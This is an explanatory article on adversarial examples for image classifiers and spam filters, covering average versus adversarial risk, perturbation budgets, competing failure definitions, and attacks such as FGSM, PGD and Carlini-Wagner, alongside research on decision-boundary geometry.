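# Adversarial examples and average accuracy as measures of where a learned predictor fails

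## Average accuracy and the definition of an adversarial example

A learned predictor is a computer program that gets its rule for turning inputs into outputs from examples rather than from a programmer. Spam filters and programs that name the object in a photograph are learned predictors. Developers usually judge such programs by accuracy, which is the share of correct outputs on randomly chosen inputs that the program did not learn from. An adversarial example is an input that someone found by searching for one that makes the program fail. Researchers first studied such inputs in spam filtering, in 2004. The field grew large after 2013, when a team from Google, New York University and elsewhere found that leading image classifiers mislabelled photographs after changes too small for a person to notice.

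Testing a predictor on randomly chosen inputs measures how often it fails under the conditions that produced the data. Searching for failures shows whether any inputs of a specified kind break it, and which ones. The two results can differ greatly for the same predictor.

### What a test set measures

Most of this research began in supervised learning, where each example pairs an input x with a label y, the right output for x. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) describes training as a search for parameter values that minimise an objective on these pairs, the training data. In a neural network, the parameters are the numbers that weight the connections between units. The objective is normally an average of a loss, which measures how wrong an output is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training relies on smoother losses, because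 a value of only 0 or 1 doesn't show which way to adjust the parameters.

A predictor can fit its training data closely and still do badly on anything new, so developers hold back a second set of pairs, the test data. The usual assumption is that every pair in both sets comes independently from one source, the data distribution D. The expected risk of a predictor f is its average loss over that distribution:

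$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Expected risk can't be computed exactly without the whole distribution, but the average loss on the test set is an unbiased estimate of it. With the 0-or-1 loss, expected risk is the error rate, and the test set gives the clean accuracy, which is the share of unmodified test inputs that the predictor gets right.

A test set measures average accuracy very well. Suppose a classifier gets 9,500 of 10,000 test inputs right. Its estimated accuracy is 95%, with a standard error of the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000, or about 0.22 percentage points, so the usual 95% confidence interval extends about 0.4 points either way. That margin depends on the accuracy and the number of test inputs, but not on how large each input is or how the classifier works inside. The same simple procedure therefore works for a spam filter with a few thousand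 word weights and for a network with a billion parameters.

The 95% average doesn't show how the model performs on any particular input. The 500 failures could be scattered over every kind of photograph, or they could all be photographs taken at night, and the average would be the same. A kind of input that turns up once in a million draws has about a 99% chance of not appearing among the 10,000. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that a model with low expected risk may perform arbitrarily badly on any given data point. It adds that if the loss has no upper limit, the estimate of the average can also vary without limit from one test set to the next, since a single rare and enormous loss can outweigh all the others.

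An average over random draws also assumes that inputs will keep arriving at random. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), a written version of a lecture on machine learning security, lists two ways an attacker can break this assumption. The attacker can send unusual inputs that the data distribution would rarely produce, or can find one ordinary input that the predictor gets wrong and send it repeatedly, which Goodfellow calls a "test set attack". If an attacker repeatedly sent any one of the 500 known failures to the classifier above, it would be wrong every time, despite its 95% accuracy.

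### Worst-case risk and adversarial risk

The obvious alternative to an average is a maximum. The worst-case risk is the largest loss on any input that could occur at all:

$$R_{\max}(f) = \sup_{(x,y)\in \mathrm{supp}(D)} \ell(f(x),y)$$

Here supp(D), the support of the distribution, is the set of pairs that D can produce. The "sup", or supremum, is a maximum that also covers cases where losses approach a limit without reaching it. Uesato and colleagues give two reasons why this quantity can't be computed in practice. An exhaustive search of the input space takes time that can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The search would also require the right answer for every input, which is what the predictor was meant to learn.

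Adversarial risk is a compromise. It keeps the test inputs and their labels, and looks for the largest loss only in a neighbourhood of each:

$$R_{\varepsilon}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} \ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the search may make, as measured by the distance d. When ε is zero, the formula reduces to expected risk, and increasing ε can never lower the result. Restricting the search to a neighbourhood solves the first problem, because standard optimisation methods can attempt a search close to a known input. It also solves the second, provided that ε is small enough for every input in the neighbourhood to have the same right answer as the original. If that condition holds and the neighbourhood contains only inputs that the distribution can produce, adversarial risk is a lower bound on worst-case risk.

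Adversarial risk takes the maximum loss in the neighbourhood of each test input, then averages these maxima over the test inputs. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, object that this ignores every point in the neighbourhood except the worst. An input where the predictor fails at one nearby point counts as much as an input where it fails under half of all small changes, though the second is far more dangerous if the changes come from random sensor noise.

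With the 0-or-1 loss, one minus the adversarial risk is the robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the predictor gets right under every change within the budget. For example, suppose a classifier gets nine of ten test inputs right, but six of those nine can each be changed within the budget so that the classifier gets them wrong. Its clean accuracy is 90%, and its robust accuracy is 30% because only three inputs remain correct under every change. The tenth input counts as a failure under both measures, since the classifier gets it wrong even with a change of size zero. An attack, meaning an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples, would have a success rate of six in nine, or 67%, if it started only from the inputs that the classifier got right, and seven in ten, or 70%, if it started from all of them, so it is worth checking which inputs a reported success rate includes.

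These figures are for a complete search. Real attacks can miss failures, so the robust accuracy that an experimenter reports after an attack is an upper limit on the true value.

Robust accuracy can rank two models in the opposite order from clean accuracy. Suppose a second classifier gets eight of the ten inputs right, and an attacker can turn only two of those eight into errors. Its clean accuracy is 80% and its robust accuracy is 60%. If a fraction q of all inputs comes from an attacker, the first classifier is right on 90 − 60q per cent of inputs and the second on 80 − 20q per cent, so the second is more accurate when q exceeds one quarter. Goodfellow made the same comparison with real models, an undefended image classifier and a version hardened against attack. The hardened version was more accurate once adversarial examples made up about 7.1% of the inputs, though Goodfellow warned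 that a cleverer attack could change this figure. Because the ranking can change, Biggio and Roli (2017) recommend plotting accuracy against the strength of the attack in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field. They illustrate this with two hypothetical classifiers whose curves cross, so that the one with better clean accuracy is the worse choice under a strong attack.

Petersen and Zech construct a case in which the gap between clean and robust accuracy is total, and a two-dimensional version is easy to check by hand. Inputs are points in a plane, and the right label is "positive" if the first coordinate is above zero. The data distribution produces only points on the horizontal axis between −1 and 1. A classifier outputs "positive" when 0.1 times the first coordinate plus 0.9 times the second is above zero. The second coordinate is zero on the axis, so the classifier is right on every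 point the distribution can produce, and no test set drawn from it would reveal an error. But the classifier gives far more weight to the second coordinate, which never varies in the data. A vertical shift of 0.12, downwards for positive points and upwards for negative ones, therefore flips the output at every data point without changing the right label. Clean accuracy is 100%, and robust accuracy at a budget of 0.12 is zero.

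The trick depends on inputs that have a right answer but never occur in the data. Where the distribution covers every meaningful input, Petersen and Zech note, a classifier that matches the truth on the data leaves no room for adversarial examples. Images are not like that. A photograph with some noise added is no longer anything that a camera produced, so it falls outside the distribution, yet a person can still say what it shows. (Uesato and colleagues formally limit the neighbourhood to inputs that the distribution can produce. Wang and colleagues drop that limit and allow any change within the permitted set.)

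### Distances and budgets

A budget means nothing without a distance. To a program, a greyscale image is a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, say from 0 for black to 1 for white. Two distances dominate the work on images:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \qquad\qquad \|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

The L-infinity size of a change is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 size is the straight-line length of the whole change. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows every pixel to change by 0.1 at once, which gives an L2 length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. An L2 limit of 2.8 allows that change too, but it also allows seven pixels to go from black to white while the rest stay the same.

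That difference affects whether the original label is still correct after the image is changed. Goodfellow looked in MNIST for the closest pairs of digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair in L2 was a 4 and a 9 at a distance of 2.83. Random noise that changed each pixel by up to 0.3 produced a recognisable 4 at an L2 distance of 4.8 from the original, so the L2 distance was larger between two versions of the same digit than between two different digits. The L-infinity distances were in the right order, at 0.3 for the noise and 0.76 for the closest pair of different digits. Under an L-infinity limit, the search cannot concentrate all of its allowed change in a few pixels to erase or draw a stroke.

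*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, includes the distance measure in its definition of an adversarial example. It also defines each input's local robust radius as the distance from the input to the classifier's decision boundary, where the output changes. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and whose radius is larger than ε. The radius depends on the distance measure, so a robust accuracy is usable only when quoted with its distance measure and budget.

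Ideally one would test a classifier on every possible input, but new inputs have no labels, and paying people to label them is slow and expensive. The experimenter therefore gives each new input the label of the nearest labelled input, and the budget ε limits the distance over which that label is assumed to hold. It should be as large as possible without changing the input's true class. Newcomers often assume that the budget is meant to keep the change invisible, which Goodfellow calls a misconception. Outside image recognition, other distances make more sense. For strings of bits, it is the Hamming distance, the number of positions that differ; for spam, it may be the number of added words. For malicious software, Goodfellow suggests dropping norms and allowing any edit that preserves the program's function.

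### When a changed input counts as a failure

The formula for adversarial risk compares the output at the new input with the label of the old one. Other authors have chosen differently, often without saying so. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the literature into three definitions. Write h for the classifier, c for the function that gives the true label, x for the original input and x′ for the input after a change within the budget.

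- Prediction change: x′ counts if h(x′) ≠ h(x). The output is no longer what it was.
- Corrupted instance: x′ counts if h(x′) ≠ c(x). The output differs from the true label of the original input.
- Error region: x′ counts if h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The output differs from the true label of the new input itself.

The last two definitions have other names in learning theory. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball" and the error-region definition "exact in the ball", where the ball is the set of inputs within the budget. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) lists the competing names side by side.

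A one-dimensional example shows that the definitions differ. Suppose the true label is positive above 0 and negative otherwise, but the classifier puts its threshold at 0.2. It is then wrong between 0 and 0.2 and right everywhere else.

| Move | Classifier's output | True label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.1 | positive, then negative | positive throughout | yes | yes | yes |
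| 0.3 to −0.05 | positive, then negative | positive, then negative | yes | yes | no |
| 0.1, not moved | negative | positive | no | yes | yes |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | negative, then positive | positive throughout | yes | no | no |

The move from 0.3 to 0.1 is the standard case and counts as a failure under every definition. The move from 0.3 to −0.05 crosses both the classifier's boundary and the true one, so the output "negative" is correct at −0.05, but the move still counts as a failure under two of the definitions. The classifier is already wrong at 0.1 before any perturbation, an error that the prediction-change definition leaves out. Moving from 0.1 to 0.25 corrects that error, yet counts as a failure under the same definition because the prediction changes.

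The definitions also give different risk figures. If inputs fall evenly between −1 and 1 and the budget is 0.1, this classifier's expected risk is 10%. Its adversarial risk is 10% by prediction change (the inputs between 0.1 and 0.3), 15% by corrupted instance (those between 0 and 0.3) and 20% by error region (those between −0.1 and 0.3). A perfect classifier, with its threshold at exactly 0, has an error-region risk of zero because it makes no errors. The other two definitions both give it a risk of 10%, because inputs within 0.1 of the boundary can still cross it, so its prediction-change risk is the same as the faulty classifier's.

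Diochnos and colleagues, and Gourdeau and colleagues, prefer the error-region definition for this reason. In an extreme example from Gourdeau and colleagues, the true label of a string of bits depends on whether the number of ones in it is odd or even. Flipping a single bit always changes the true label, so under the corrupted-instance definition the true function itself has an adversarial risk of 100% at a budget of one bit. Large budgets produce a similar oddity. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that when the budget covers the whole input space, the true function is still the best classifier by the error-region measure, but the best by the corrupted-instance measure is one that always gives the same output. On the number line, if the search can reach any point, any classifier that uses both labels fails on every input, while one that always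 outputs "positive" fails only on the negative half.

The three definitions also disagree in a classic learning problem studied by Diochnos and colleagues, in which the true rule is "positive if these particular bits are all 1" and the learner must find out which bits. Suppose the true rule involves four bits and the learned rule involves those four plus sixteen superfluous ones. On a random string, about half of the twenty bits are 0, so it takes about ten flips to make the learned rule output "positive", and the rule looks very robust by the first two definitions. But about two flips will set the four bits that matter. The true label is then positive while the learned rule still outputs "negative", so the new string is an error and the rule is much less robust by the third definition. Their experiments with two standard learning algorithms supported this analysis.

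Almost nobody measures error-region risk because it requires the true label of every changed input, and Wang and colleagues remark that those labels usually do not exist. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore have to assume a learner that can consult the true function about inputs outside the training set. The corrupted-instance definition requires only the labels already in the test set, and Wang and colleagues adopt it for their own risk measures. Prediction change requires no labels, which makes it the natural starting point for models trained without them. However, a network that always gives the same wrong answer never changes its prediction, so it scores perfectly on this measure.

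In practice, experimenters try to make the choice of definition irrelevant. If no change within the budget alters the true label, a condition that Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree. If the classifier is also right on the original inputs, the prediction-change definition agrees with them too. Petersen and Zech include both conditions in their definition, which requires that x′ be close to x and belong to the same true class, and that the classifier be right about x and wrong about x′. They also give the true label a third value for nonsense inputs, so that labeling a picture of pure noise does not count as an error. In the number-line example, only the move from 0.3 to 0.1 meets their definition. Truth proximity is a reasonable assumption for images with small budgets, but as the budget grows, more of the measured "failures"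 may be inputs on which the classifier was right.

### A definition without a small change

Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial example" while co-writing the 2013 paper that introduced it, and has since argued for a much broader definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to make a model err. Goodfellow concedes that the field has no agreed definition, and the term's usage has changed over time.

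The wide definition allows large changes to an input, and also inputs that no one has changed. Goodfellow's example is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, taken to find a setting that would confuse a leading image-recognition model. The model tagged it only as "material". A prediction is correct if it matches the truth about the picture, even if people perceive something else. Human labels are just the best available stand-in for that truth. People fall for optical illusions, and Goodfellow would like a machine to be harder to fool than they are.

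The third feature, that the attacker must intend a mistake but need not cause one, matters most for measurement. If an input counted as adversarial only once it had fooled the model, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could use it to compare models. Including failed attempts makes the comparison possible. However, the resulting rate depends on both the model and the effort put into attacking it, so a low rate may reflect a weak attack.

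A fixed limit on how much an input can change defines a set of labelled inputs before anyone starts searching. A computer can then score thousands of attempts without human help, and a mathematician can hope to prove that the set contains no failure. The wide definition provides no such set, since no one can list all confusing photographs of apples. But few real attackers have to stay within 0.3 of a test image. Goodfellow describes the small-change setting as a "toy game", valuable for basic research because it is clear and hard to win, but mostly irrelevant to practical security. What is realistic depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. Results under either definition mean little without one.

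### From spam filters to deep networks

The researchers who first encountered adversarial examples were working on systems with real attackers, such as spam filters. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004 and say that dating its start to ten years later, with deep networks, is a misconception. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who is penalized for every change to a message. The classifier was naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time. It gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if the sum of its words' weights passes a threshold. The simulated spammer knew the weights, kept the original text of the message and could add at most 20 words, starting with the ones most typical of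 legitimate mail.

On a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones, an accuracy of nearly 97%. When the spammer could add words, the filter missed all 481 spam messages, but its accuracy was still about 83% because most of the mail was legitimate and unaltered. Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that took the spammer's strategy into account. It missed only 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones, though it had been given the spammer's exact strategy.

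Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, then tested the same kind of attack on filters they had trained on half a million messages from Hotmail users. They compared naive Bayes with a maximum-entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but sets them to separate the two classes as well as possible. When both filters were adjusted to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum-entropy filter was more accurate, letting through 31% fewer spam messages. It also had more extreme weights. The word most useful to a spammer supplied 63% of what was needed to get a typical blocked message past it, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

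Whether a spammer could exploit this depended on what the spammer could find out. A spammer who could send test messages could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 30 words. One who had to guess from public word lists needed up to 150, and naive Bayes was generally the easier target. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried it. Accuracy on ordinary mail would not have predicted these results.

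Word weights are so simple that their weakness seems obvious in hindsight, and it was reasonable to hope that deep neural networks would not share it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, expected that a tiny change to an image would not change the output of a network that generalises well, because such a change cannot turn one object into another. They used a computer to search for the smallest change, in L2, that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and found one for every image they tried, on each of the networks they studied. In one set of examples, the altered photographs look the same as the originals, but the network labels every one of them an ostrich. Biggio and other colleagues had published a similar attack on neural networks earlier in 2013.

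Szegedy and colleagues trained two small networks on handwritten digits, with test errors of 1.64% and 1.54%. Adversarial distortions averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the networks' accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.3 per pixel, about five times as strong, caused errors on only 5% and 4.3% of the same images. In another test, the network still classified about half the digits correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the failures lie in small "pockets" close to ordinary images, which random sampling around an image will hardly ever hit.

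## Searching for inputs that fool an image classifier

The failures that Szegedy and colleagues found are very close to ordinary images, but adding random noise almost never produces them. An attack finds them by calculating how to change the image. Training involves calculating how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, then adjusting the parameters to lower the loss. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and uses the same kind of calculation to find how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. These rates of change, one for each number in the image, make up the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, can calculate all of them in a single backward pass.

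The speaker in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* says that gradient descent is basically the only way to make adversarial examples. That exaggerates slightly, since some attacks use only a model's outputs, but it is true of the main attacks.

The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, designed for speed. It takes one step:

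$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big)$$

The step moves every pixel value by the full budget ε, up if brightening it would raise the loss and down otherwise. Only the sign of the loss's rate of change with each value matters, because an L-infinity budget lets each value move by ε regardless of the others. In the best-known example, a network labelled a photograph "panda" before the step and "gibbon" after it. Each value changed by 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record.

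This form of FGSM is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label and lowers the loss for that label instead.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why such a small change can be enough. It multiplies each number in the image by a weight and adds up the results. In this example, a score above zero gives the right label. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, a photograph scores +0.5, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8/255, the usual limit for this collection.

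The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each move takes only about 0.0003 off the score, but all 3,072 moves work in the same direction. If the signs of the moves are random instead, most of them cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of values:

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

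The aligned change takes the score from +0.5 to −0.46 and flips the answer. The random one typically leaves it between 0.48 and 0.52. To flip the answer by chance, random signs would have to produce a shift 29 times their typical size, which happens less than once in 10¹⁷⁹ attempts. Yet the two changes are equally large in both L-infinity and L2. (The example ignores values so close to black or white that they can't move the full distance.)

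The attacker needs to get only about 76% of the signs right here, compared with 50% by chance, so a rough estimate of the weights is enough. The advantage of an aligned change over a random one also grows with the size of the image. An aligned change has √3072, or about 55, times the effect at this resolution, and about 388 times the effect on an image of 150,528 values, a common input size for larger photographs.

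Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this as the main explanation for adversarial examples in deep networks too. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the aligned change shifts the score by εmn, so even a tiny ε can shift it a lot if n is large enough. Deep networks aren't linear, but their designers build them from units that behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train.

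### The first experiments

Szegedy and colleagues had no such shortcut in 2013. For each image x and chosen wrong label l, they looked for a change r that minimised

$$c\,|r| + \ell(f(x+r),\,l)$$

while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The first term penalises large changes and the second penalises failure to produce the label. They solved this with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method, and tried different values of c to find the smallest change that worked. On AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 per pixel value.

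Their tests on handwritten digits included linear classifiers as well as networks. The three linear classifiers were wrong on 7.4%, 9.4% and 20% of test images, and reducing their accuracy on the training images to zero took average distortions of 0.062, 0.10 and 0.14 respectively. The two small networks had test errors of about 1.6% and needed average distortions of only about 0.06. The least accurate model therefore needed more than twice as much distortion as the most accurate. The linear classifiers' results also show that the weakness isn't peculiar to deep networks.

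FGSM made such tests quick to run. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits with a budget of 0.25, which left them easy for a person to read, and raised the error rate of a shallow linear-type classifier to 99.9%. A maxout network, a deep network made of piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The error rate of a simpler classifier that only had to tell 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. Averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks didn't help much, since an attack on the whole group still produced a 91.1% error rate.

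A radial basis function network behaved differently. It responds strongly only to inputs near a stored template, so its output doesn't keep rising along a straight line. It still got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those answers was 1.2%, which fits the linear explanation. However, such networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train deeper versions ended in high error on the training data.

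Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. This cut the maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The result was encouraging, but it applied to an attack that takes only one step.

### Taking more than one step

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image for the whole move. If the network's response bends along the way, some of the signs will be wrong by the end. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

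$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that returns the image to the permitted neighbourhood whenever a step leaves it. With an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value. An experimenter usually starts from a random point in the neighbourhood and can repeat the search from other points, keeping the result that is worst for the classifier.

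Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD both to train networks and to test them. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained on PGD examples, classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly. With a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Only the thoroughness of the search differed between these three tests, so stopping at FGSM would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten points. They also found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget learned to handle that narrow set of images but had no robustness to PGD.

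To see where more steps and restarts stop finding more failures, the team ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist, and 100,000 starts are very few in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

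### Looking for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD fix a budget and look for the largest loss within it. The search of 2013 did the reverse, fixing the outcome and looking for the smallest change that produces it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed that approach into a much stronger attack. They minimise

$$\|\delta\| + c\cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\, 0\big)$$

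where δ is the change, t is the chosen wrong label, and Z holds the network's raw scores for the classes, before it converts them to probabilities. The function g measures how far label t is behind the leading label, and reaches zero when t catches up. The constant c sets the balance between the two aims. If c is too small, the search settles for a tiny change that doesn't alter the label. If it is too large, the search rushes to the new label by an unnecessarily long route. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search, which repeatedly narrows the range of possible values, to find the smallest c that works.

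They arrived at g by comparing seven formulas, and the choice made a threefold difference to the size of the changes found. The worst was the ordinary training loss, which earlier attacks had mostly used. Their comparison of attacks under the L-infinity distance used 1,000 images from each of three collections, including ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each attack had to produce a wrong label picked at random, with no limit on the size of the change:

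| Attack | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42% (0.26) | 51% (0.029) | 2% (0.064) |
| FGSM repeated in small steps | 100% (0.19) | 100% (0.014) | 99% (0.01) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% (0.16) | 100% (0.013) | 100% (0.006) |

The percentages are attack success rates, and the figures in brackets are the average change in successful attacks. FGSM did far better on ImageNet when any wrong label counted, succeeding on every image with an average change of 0.004. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker set a harder goal.

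A minimum-change attack estimates each image's distance from the decision boundary, called its local robust radius. These distances can be used to estimate robust accuracy at every budget at once. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) lists their average or median as a common alternative to the worst-case loss within a budget. The drawback of minimum-change attacks is their running time. Carlini and Wagner's L2 and L-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though none took more than a few minutes per image.

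### Attacks without access to the model

All of these methods need the network's parameters to calculate a gradient. In their review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) call this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the model's outputs. The attacker may see probabilities or only the final label, may be limited in the number of queries, and may or may not have the training data.

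An attacker without access to the target network's internals can train a substitute network, attack that, and try the resulting images on the target. This often works because adversarial examples transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer by splitting 60,000 images of digits into two halves and training networks on each. They altered images until one network misclassified all of them, and a network of the same design trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%. Enlarging the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel raised that error rate to 43%, while random noise of the same strength caused less than 3% errors. A network of a different design trained on the same half as the original misclassified 98% of the images with the larger changes.

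The linear explanation accounts for some of this. If networks trained on the same task learn similar effective weights, a change aligned with one network's weights will be roughly aligned with another's, and the worked example showed that rough alignment is enough. Goodfellow and colleagues also checked whether different models make the same mistake. When both the maxout network and a linear-type classifier got an altered digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout network and the less linear radial basis function network.

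Transferred adversarial images are a serious threat to a deployed system, but they are a poor measure of robustness because they can miss many of a network's failures. The CIFAR-10 network that was 50.0% accurate under seven steps of PGD was 64.2% accurate when Mądry and colleagues ran the same attack on an independently trained copy and transferred the images. When the copy had been trained only on unmodified images, the target network's accuracy was 86.0%, slightly below its accuracy on clean images. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows everything about the model. Robustness to such an attacker implies robustness to one who knows less, but the reverse doesn't hold.

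### Pockets or broad regions

Szegedy and colleagues compared their "pockets" to the rational numbers among the reals, which are rare but close to every point. Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed, arguing from their linear account that failures fill broad, continuous regions, because moving an input in any direction sufficiently aligned with the gradient is enough to fool the classifier.

Later measurements suggest that adversarial examples occupy broad regions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and searched around each for the nearest point where the label changes. They then looked for the nearest such point at right angles to the first direction, then at right angles to both, and so on through 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and it usually stayed short between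 the chosen directions too. For an ordinarily trained network, the changes were still too small to see at the fiftieth direction. The training method affected the distance to the boundary much more than the network's design or test accuracy did. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter.

The evidence for near-linearity is mixed. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that the raw score for the new label rose almost linearly. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports an exact count of the linear pieces in a network's response along a line, and the FGSM direction crossed significantly more pieces than a random direction. The linear explanation assumes that the image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. The two findings are compatible if the pieces join at shallow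 angles, so that the response bends often but stays close to a straight line. PGD's advantage over FGSM shows that the bending still affects how well an attack works.

Some theorems derive adversarial examples from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out that one such argument explains why failures are everywhere but not why a method as crude as FGSM finds them so easily.

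### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) starts from the classes instead of the images. Its main example is a CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

For each class, the researchers studied the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. This set is too large to list, so they sampled it. Each sample began as random noise. They followed the gradient to raise the network's confidence in a class such as "cat", clipped pixel values to the valid range, and stopped once the confidence passed 90%. The results usually still looked like noise to a person.

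They then estimated the dimension of the set, roughly the number of independent ways in which its members vary. Their main measure was the participation ratio:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. For the network's classes, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The network's figure is only a lower bound because the method needs enormous numbers of samples in high dimensions.

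The result also held for CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions rather than with class labels. CLIP scores how similar an image is to any text, and real photographs typically score about 0.3 for a simple matching description. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that scored at least 0.6 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and found a participation ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528. The ratio was about the same for a meaningless string of letters, and all the samples looked like noise.

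Next they compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from a public leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70%. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional class regions, although nobody had trained them for that. Turning a noise image into a confident example of a class also took larger changes in these networks. Even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, some samples from the lowest-dimensional classes were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer, while a network with 43.21% produced nothing recognisable.

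Salvatore and colleagues conclude that high dimension is the origin of adversarial examples, and that networks cannot become fully robust without reducing it. They argue that a region extending in almost every direction must pass close to almost every image. They illustrate this with a simplified model in which the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in D-dimensional space. Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds an average of 1/6 to its squared distance from a random point, so the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

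The correlations don't establish this causal claim. Adversarial training could push class boundaries away from images and, separately, make the regions less spread out. No experiment in the study changed the dimension while holding the training method fixed. The ellipsoid model shows that dimension can affect distance, but not that it accounts for real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, while a budget of 8/255 allows a length of at most 1.74.

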